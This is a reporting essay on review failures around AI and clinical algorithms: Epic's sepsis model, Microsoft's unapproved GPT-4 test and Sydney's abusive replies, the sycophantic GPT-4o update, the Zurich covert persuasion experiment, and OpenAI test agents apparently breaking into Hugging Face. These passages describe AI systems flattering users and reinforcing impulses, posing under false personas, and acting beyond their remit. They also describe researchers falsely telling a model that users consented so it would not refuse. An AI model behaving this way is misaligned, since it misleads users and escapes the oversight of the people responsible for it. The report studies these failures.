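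| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most to doctors because a warning gives them new information only if it comes before they suspect sepsis. At that stage the model was no better than chance. Its positive predictive value was about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so a patient who triggered an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

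Part of the drop occurred because the record contains less data early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without the clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which fits the explanation that it relied partly on what doctors had already done. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, told reporters that she also suspected this reliance, but thought it might be unintentional.

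### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. After the 2024 study, a spokesperson said that several organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. This is a reasonable point, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still get a busy team to start antibiotics sooner, and neither Michigan study measured whether patients did better. However, Kamran and colleagues cite research elsewhere in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

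Michigan may also have been an unusually hard place to test the model. Researchers examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Many hospitals probably got better results than Michigan did. But this variation strengthens the case for local testing, because another hospital could not predict from Epic's figure or Michigan's how the alarm would perform on its own wards.

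Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients' records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic also trained it on a consensus clinical definition of sepsis, which suggests the company accepted at least part of the criticism.

The new version is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. It was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians,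 depending on the health system.

With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the model's alerts were still false. Catching that share of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. The model also gives no reliable prediction in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The analysis excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason, so at that threshold the alarm would catch at most about 42% of all cases there.

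The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, so that alerts could not influence the doctors' orders and distort the results, but they couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alarm for patient care. The study appeared more than three years after the second version came out. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using that version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

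### How many hospitals test their models

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. They found that 65% used predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. About 79% got models from the company that supplied their records software, MedTech Dive reported. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to test. Nong warned that poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that may not suit their patients, and that these hospitals are the least able to check.

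The figures have since improved. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI checked at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024. The share that checked all or most of them rose from 63% to 71% in a year. This second measure is probably the better comparison with Nong's 61%, which appears to count hospitals the same way.

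These are hospitals' own answers, and only about half of those invited took part in 2024. A hospital that says it evaluated a model may have repeated Michigan's analysis or only looked at a vendor's dashboard. Few evaluations are likely to separate scores from before a doctor's first order from those after it. Without that step, the original model looked excellent, with an AUC of 0.87. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025.

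### What FDA's current guidance requires

Under the Cures Act, decision-support software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria. The current guidance, which FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads them:

- The software must not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It must display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
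- It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It must let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

None of these criteria sets a standard of accuracy, so software that meets all four needs no FDA review, however often it is wrong. If it fails any of them, it is a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance before selling it. The agency also says it won't enforce the rules for some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

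A sepsis alarm probably does not qualify for either kind of leniency. In one FDA example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from routine data, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms also predict events hours ahead. CITI Program, which trains researchers, interprets the guidance to mean that time-critical sepsis alerts are devices.

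The guidance is not binding, so how much protection this gives patients depends on enforcement. Lawyers disagree about the direction of policy. Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* says that in the January revision the FDA reads the exemption more broadly and is more willing to leave rules unenforced. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

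In May 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis alarm from Bayesian Health, based on research at Johns Hopkins University. Its developers say it reduced deaths by nearly 20%, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). The company says it is the first AI system the FDA has cleared to monitor patients continuously for sepsis. If that is right, hospitals had by then used Epic's alarm for about eight years without FDA clearance.

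## Two chatbot releases and the internal reviews before them

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours, according to Semafor in 2023. The company apologised and promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

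### The Deployment Safety Board

When Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine seven years later, it had a formal review process. The chatbot ran on models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, and the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine the most capable models. Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff gave the board a written record of the risks they had found and how they had measured and addressed them. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

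This was more demanding than sign-off by a single team, but both companies stood to gain from a launch. Microsoft points out that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them to. Because the arrangement was voluntary, nobody outside the two companies was in a position to notice if a model went to users without a review.

### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, with Bing users in India, reportedly without the board's approval. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, and OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless the advice came from people lower down in OpenAI.

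OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to supervise the company, heard about the test by chance when one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it at the meeting. Former director Helen Toner said the board also learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

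The public found out about a year and a half after the test, from former employees. The New York Times reported the claim on 4 June 2024. In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders that the early use of GPT-4 in India had directly violated OpenAI's internal safety procedures (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, 2024). Both had resigned from OpenAI and were urging the state to pass a bill that would make AI developers publish safety protocols and would protect whistleblowers. They also said OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or else lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. This may help explain why the lapse stayed secret for so long.

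Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The evidence that the safety board had not approved the test comes mainly from people who worked at OpenAI. One of them, Rosie Campbell, repeated the claim in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Campbell had joined OpenAI in 2021, so she worked there at the time of the test.

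### The complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney had become abusive after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes how Gupta warned the chatbot that its behaviour might be reported, and it replied that nobody would listen. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative did not seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing.

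Fortune could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were genuine, though they closely resemble what American users saw three months later. The replies may also have come from a model older than GPT-4. Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", and it did not mention GPT-4.

The forum posts apparently never reached the people running the project. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft already had the evidence it needed, as did Uber, which recorded its operators but rarely watched the videos. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, drew attention to the thread in February 2023, when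 the behaviour was already international news.

### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in early February 2023. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that the service was not ready, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Within days, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and claimed he was unhappily married.

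By 17 February Microsoft had begun limiting conversations, Fortune (2023) reported. Users could send five messages per chat and 50 per day. Microsoft also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search business, explained that very long chats could confuse the model and produce answers in a tone the company had not intended.

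Microsoft tested the chatbot before the preview. According to its summit paper, specialists spent many rounds trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and other testers used it as ordinary people would. The paper also lists the cap on exchanges per session among Bing's safety measures, though Microsoft imposed it only after the preview had gone wrong. Ribas's explanation suggests that the testers had not tried enough long conversations, or had not recognised the problems in those they did try.

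Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an interview in which another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, argued that a company has to test its product with people. They have a point, but Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab and had not acted on a user's report.

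It is unclear whether a safety board review would have changed much. Microsoft says the board did review GPT-4 at some point, and the public preview still went badly. The damage was also slight. Some users had unpleasant conversations, and the company was embarrassed. Saunders and Kokotajlo accept that no catastrophe followed, but they attribute this to the models' limited abilities and argue that a company that skips its procedure for a harmless system might do the same for a dangerous one.

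### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 had a different cause. The company ran its usual checks on an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and launched it anyway. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, and besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI gave two explanations. On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it described the training and the review much more fully.

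OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals. Each signal scores a different quality of an answer, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it, and its weight determines how much it influences the model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

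As a simplified example, suppose the total reward is *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂, where *r*₁ is the main signal, *r*₂ is users' approval, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. If a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on *r*₁ but three points higher on *r*₂, it gets the higher total whenever *w*₂ is more than a third of *w*₁. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though nobody decided to reward it.

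### The checks before the release

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that a new version of its model goes through.

| Check | What it examines | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model seems to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
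| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who receive the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The testers did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it, but no test before deployment measured it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

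The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and its own experts' vague unease. It launched, citing users' positive response, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

### Why the review missed the problem

The A/B test was the check most likely to reveal how people would react to the new version, but it relied on much the same information as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, then tested it partly by counting thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on such a test. The training and the test therefore shared a weakness, known in the Swiss cheese model as aligned holes.

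Ratings also show how a user feels about an answer at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may be pleased to read that the plan is brave and learn only months later that it was a mistake. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an update badly affected one user in a thousand. In a test with 10,000 users, that would be ten people, and their ratings would barely change the average even if they disliked the new version. Among 500 million weekly users, it would be half a million people.

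The safety evaluations mostly tested for risks other than sycophancy. Sycophancy can occur without a malicious user or a dangerous capability, so an update that made the model more flattering could pass every test for help with weapons or cyberattacks. CyberScoop reported that a revised OpenAI policy on testing models before release, also from April 2025, focused on severe harms and explicitly excluded abuses involving persuasion. The joint board with Microsoft also used capability thresholds to decide which models to review. Such thresholds help a company focus on the most dangerous models, but a change in a model's personality may never trigger a review.

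OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. If a few experienced testers feel uneasy about almost every new version, a company that stopped each time would release very little, and OpenAI has not said how often such unease turns out to be justified. But OpenAI could have waited a week, asked the testers what bothered them and written a test for it, without abandoning the update. A short delay would probably have done little harm, because this was one of a series of changes to the model's personality and helpfulness that OpenAI expected users to find fairly subtle.

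### The withdrawal and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company was convinced by user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Microsoft had taken almost three months to act on the kind of behaviour that Gupta reported.

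The most important of the changes OpenAI promised was to let problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality block a launch. It committed to this even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its launch
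- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept the promise about testing. The system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, included results for sycophancy, and GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o. These were the company's own tests, and the results don't show whether a bad score would have stopped the launch. OpenAI later paused staff access to its model for long tasks, which suggests that it sometimes acts on observed behaviour. But that was internal use, where a pause is much less disruptive than delaying a product.

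The promise to let testers' judgement block a launch is much harder to check. An outsider can see that a company launched a product but not whether anyone objected beforehand. Even a cancelled launch would be weak evidence unless the company explained why it cancelled.

### Later claims of harm

Some people say that ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users did serious damage. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) responded to an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about users whom the chatbot's answers had reportedly sent "spiraling". In his dispute with OpenAI, Musk cited lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT played a part in cases of self-harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety*. These are allegations, not court findings, and Musk runs a competing AI company.

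The April update also does not explain all such cases, since it was in full use for only a few days. People had described ChatGPT reinforcing delusions before then, and a harmful relationship with a chatbot may develop over months. The update probably strengthened an existing tendency. If so, restoring the previous version undid the increase but left the original tendency, which OpenAI's release process had not been measuring either.

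### A skipped review and an outweighed warning

The two failures call for different remedies. In India, nothing seems to have stopped Microsoft from breaking the rule that required the safety board's approval. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, which may have made it easier for Microsoft to go ahead alone. A stronger arrangement would make approval necessary in practice, for example by withholding the passwords needed to run a model until the board has recorded its decision. Drug trials similarly need an ethics committee's approval before they can begin.

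Such a technical lock would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which had been through the whole process. The weakness was that the testers' warning had no defined role in the launch decision. OpenAI could have required whoever approved the launch to answer the testers in writing, as the FDA recommends for advice from data monitoring boards. The company could still have launched the update, but the approver would have had to explain why the testers' unease did not matter, and might have noticed that the A/B test could not show whether it did.

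Neither remedy helps much if the launch date is already fixed. In an article carried by the Sun Journal, three anonymous sources said that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to rush through a new testing procedure before the original GPT-4o's release in May 2024, to meet a date set by the company's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

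Unlike the India test, the GPT-4o decision became public within days, because users could see the result and OpenAI chose to explain it. But almost everything known about that review comes from OpenAI, and no outside auditor has published a check of its account. In its first explanation, OpenAI acknowledged that the update was a mistake but did not mention that some of its testers had sensed a problem before the launch. It disclosed this only later.

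## The University of Zurich's persuasion experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich used AI to write comments arguing with people on Reddit, a website of discussion forums, and hid that AI had written them. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised the team to obey the platform's rules. The team broke those rules, and the committee had no power to stop it.

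The forum, r/changemyview, has almost four million users. Users post opinions and invite others to challenge them, and they award a "delta" to replies that lead them to reconsider. This made the forum attractive for studying persuasion, because users state publicly which arguments worked on them. The forum's rules ban AI-generated comments.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers have not revealed their names. Their short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives most of the details. Software screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three groups.

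| Group | Basis for the reply | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the person who wrote it | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters, for comparison | – | 3% | 2–3% |

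For the personalised group, a separate AI model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The researchers told this model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This was false, and the researchers presumably included it so that the model would not refuse the task.

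The system then wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that it would look like a person's reply. The team said it had created 13 accounts, according to Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reported more than 1,700 comments in total.

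Some comments included invented life stories. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

### Reasons to doubt the results

The draft claims that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. The personalised replies did better than those of 99% of the forum's regular commenters.

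The comparison between the three AI groups is the most reliable part of the study, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. It showed no clear effect from profiling, the most intrusive part of the design. Personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The comparison with humans is weaker. People choose which posts to answer, and some put in little effort, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts. The researchers checked that the AI's advantage did not come only from replying quickly.

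The researchers also discarded every post that was later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061 posts. If posters who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their posts, this would have inflated the AI's success rate. Assuming the three groups were about the same size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its rate across all 1,061 would have been 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The deletions therefore probably don't explain the whole difference, but the AI's true advantage could be much smaller than the draft reported.

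The false identities make the result harder to interpret. A comment from a supposed trauma counsellor may persuade because of the claimed experience, and the study cannot separate this from the quality of the argument. An AI that told the truth about itself might do much worse. But a propagandist would probably lie too, so the experiment may be a better guide to malicious than to honest use. A delta also shows only that someone who had asked for counterarguments found one convincing at the time, not that the change of mind lasted.

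According to the draft, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that the accounts were undetectable. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said in a statement that the company had detected many of the accounts, according to Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects*. The draft has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers later decided not to publish the results.

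### What the ethics committee reviewed

The committee received the application in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the application described a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". Of the project's four studies, only the Reddit study involved AI agents talking to people in online forums.

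The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. To comply with the rules, the researchers would have needed the moderators' permission or a different design.

But the advice was not legally binding, partly because Swiss law treats medical and social research differently. The Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, according to the committee's guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). Researchers in those fields must apply to a cantonal ethics committee. A study of political persuasion normally falls outside the act,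 which leaves only the faculty's own committee to review it.

The University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), or rules of procedure, sets out that committee's powers. The committee has at least seven members, most of them professors in the faculty and at least one from elsewhere. Its opinion can be positive, positive with conditions, or negative. The rules include no procedure for checking afterwards whether researchers met the conditions, and no penalty if they did not. By contrast, the ethics committee for a drug trial can withdraw its approval. Members must also keep applications confidential, so a worried member of the Zurich committee could not simply have warned Reddit.

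The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the ethics committee had approved the study. This was misleading if its approval depended on obeying Reddit's rules. Otherwise, the committee had approved a deceptive experiment and left the researchers free to ignore its main objections.

It is also unclear who was responsible when the experiment began. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). It said that none of its own researchers or students were working on the project then, and that responsibility lay with the project's researchers. If so, the team was relying on approval from an institution that no longer supervised it.

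### The change of plan and the comment checks

According to the forum's moderators, the researchers switched from the value-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee again. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on comments that had earned deltas. The draft is consistent with this account, since two of its three groups used these methods, but it does not explain when or why the plan changed.

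The Zurich rules on changes were looser than those for drug trials. Under these rules, researchers "should" submit a change if they judged that it meant they could no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on a self-assessment checklist.

The test may not even have caught the profiling. A pre-experiment version of the checklist, Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), asks whether people will take part without knowing it. For the Reddit study the answer was presumably already "yes", so personalisation would not have changed it. The checklist also asks whether researchers will ask participants to reveal sensitive information or attitudes such as political preferences. The Zurich team did not ask for this information, because a model inferred it from participants' old posts. A researcher who read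 the question literally could have answered "no" before and after the change.

The remaining safeguard was human review. The researchers said that a member of their team had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. The reviewer could have stopped any comment, but was not independent, because the team needed to post comments to complete its experiment. The team also evidently approved posting in the voice of an invented rape survivor.

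### The disclosure and the reactions

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, according to Creative Collaboration's *Anonymous researchers used AI bots to experiment on a Reddit debate subreddit* (2025). Ho (2025) reported in The Washington Post that the researchers had contacted them as "part of a disclosure step". On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment and said they had complained to the university.

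The researchers argued that it was important for society to know how persuasive AI could be, and that revealing the AI's role would have made the study unfeasible. They described the setting as ethical because people came to the forum to hear arguments against their views. They apologised for breaking the rules but thought the study justified it. In their draft, they also defended experimenting in public on scientific grounds, because most earlier studies used paid volunteers who knew researchers were observing them and might not behave as they would in an ordinary argument.

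In a reply quoted by Willison, the moderators said that other researchers had already studied AI manipulation extensively without experimenting on people who had not consented. They said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* reports that they wanted the university to block publication, arguing that it would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same.

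Reddit banned the accounts. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would send formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling might have violated data protection law, but she had not opened a formal investigation. She first needed to establish whether the university or the individual researchers had carried out the study.

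The university at first played down the harm. In a reply that the moderators published, it said that the project had yielded important insights, that the risks, including trauma, were minimal, and that suppressing publication would therefore be disproportionate. The moderators also reported that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It is unclear how much the warning meant if, as the university later said, the lead researcher had already left.

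Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed with the university about the risk. She called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and pointed to users' reactions as evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself, Retraction Watch reported. People who can't tell whether they are arguing with a person may stop taking part. Reviewers who consider only the risk to each participant would miss this kind of harm.

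The researchers later issued a fuller apology for the discomfort they might have caused and voluntarily decided not to publish, though their draft was already circulating.

### When researchers may deceive people

Research ethics permits deception in some cases. Psychology researchers sometimes hide the exact purpose of an experiment because participants who know it may behave differently. The Zurich committee's rules require studies to follow the codes of the American Psychological Association and the Swiss Psychological Society. According to the University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), the Swiss code allows deception only when the expected benefit justifies it and the research cannot achieve its purpose without it. Researchers must tell participants about the deception at the end.

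In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, adds that the risk must be low. She would also require permission from whoever is responsible for the community, just as researchers ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

Hurst defines a low-risk study as one with only the kind of risk people face in daily life. Arguing with strangers who may be lying about themselves is ordinary on Reddit, which is probably the best argument for the university's view that the experiment was low-risk. That argument is much less convincing for the invented victims and counsellors. A rape survivor might have answered such a comment with her own story and learned months later that she had confided in a program. Hurst thinks the trauma therapist persona would probably have ruled out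 a low-risk classification, but says she might not have foreseen that persona if she had been on the committee. This makes the committee's decision more understandable, but also shows why someone independent needed to see the comments once the experiment was running.

The researchers could have asked the moderators about possible designs before deciding that none would work. The moderators might have refused, but the difficulty of getting permission was a poor reason not to ask. The researchers were right that users would probably have responded differently to comments labelled as AI, but people can agree to take part in a study without learning which comments are AI-written. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models with a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, which avoided deceiving anyone on the forum. This was only a partial substitute, because researchers cannot learn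 from an old discussion how the original poster would have replied to the AI.

Knowing how well AI can change people's minds is valuable, particularly if governments or companies might use AI persuasion covertly, but the experiment was less valuable than the question it addressed. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics committee in the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the project's scientific quality "more than dubious". That may be too harsh, since the random assignment between AI groups was sound. But the headline claim depended on a non-random comparison with humans, and a better-designed study might not have required so much deception.

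**Debriefing.** A debriefing tells participants what researchers did and why. Under the American code, this should happen by the end of data collection, and people who were deceived must be able to withdraw their data. The Zurich guide for applicants, issued after the experiment, also requires written consent before researchers use data they collected covertly. The Reddit team told the moderators but, according to 404 Media, did not inform the users. Many learned about the experiment from the moderators' announcement, and anyone who had left the forum may never have heard. The team had their usernames and could have written to them, but it calculated its results before they had any chance to object, while its draft still described the experiment as ongoing.

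The experiment therefore most clearly failed the requirement to debrief participants. The researchers could have done this without weakening the results, because the experiment would already have ended. Consent is also needed outside universities. In 2026, for example, AI tests reached organisations that had not agreed to take part.

### Testing persuasion with consent

Researchers can learn a lot about AI persuasion from people who agree to take part. In one such study, 955 participants each described a belief that most experts would reject, such as a conspiracy theory, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which used facts and evidence to argue against the belief. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions and found that the conversations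 could reduce belief whether or not people recognised the AI as AI.

This design has advantages over the Reddit experiment besides consent. A confidence rating measures how far someone's view changed, while a delta records only whether the poster awarded one. Random assignment also allows a fair comparison between conditions. If the AI persuades people who know it is an AI, hiding its identity may be less necessary than the Zurich researchers believed. However, that finding comes from one kind of belief and might not apply to a heated political argument.

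Researchers can deceive participants within limits even when the participants know they are in a study and have consented to it. For example, researchers can say that a study is about news in general when it is about false news, and explain the true purpose afterwards. The Irish psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, whose work Swissinfo describes, consider such deception necessary for some research on misinformation.

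The drawback of laboratory experiments, as the Zurich team identified, is that people who sign up for them differ from people who argue on forums for fun, and they know they are being watched. A study on a forum that had agreed to it might be a reasonable compromise. The moderators could announce the research in advance, let users opt out and exclude false claims about traumatic experiences. The study would lose some realism, but researchers could estimate how much that mattered by comparing the results with those from the laboratory.

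### Changes at the university

After the moderators' announcement, the university said the committee intended to adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. It also promised to examine what had happened and how it had assessed the project.

The faculty's current checklist, *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (University of Zurich, 2026), includes a new question, absent from the 2022 version, about whether a study might conflict with the norms or guidelines of a platform or community whose members take part. According to the notes, respecting those norms often requires working with the community's representatives. Researchers don't have to follow every local rule, but they must weigh the ethical consequences of breaking one and justify doing so. Anyone planning the Reddit experiment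 now would have to answer "yes" to this question.

The 2022 checklist instructed researchers to apply for approval if they answered "yes" to any of its main questions, but the current one only recommends applying. Under the committee's September 2025 guide, researchers also decide for themselves whether a change to a group of studies needs another review.

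## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its agents until a week after it ended. Unlike the Zurich researchers, who chose to experiment on people who had not agreed to take part, OpenAI deployed an experimental system unintentionally. It had expected the test to affect nobody outside the company.

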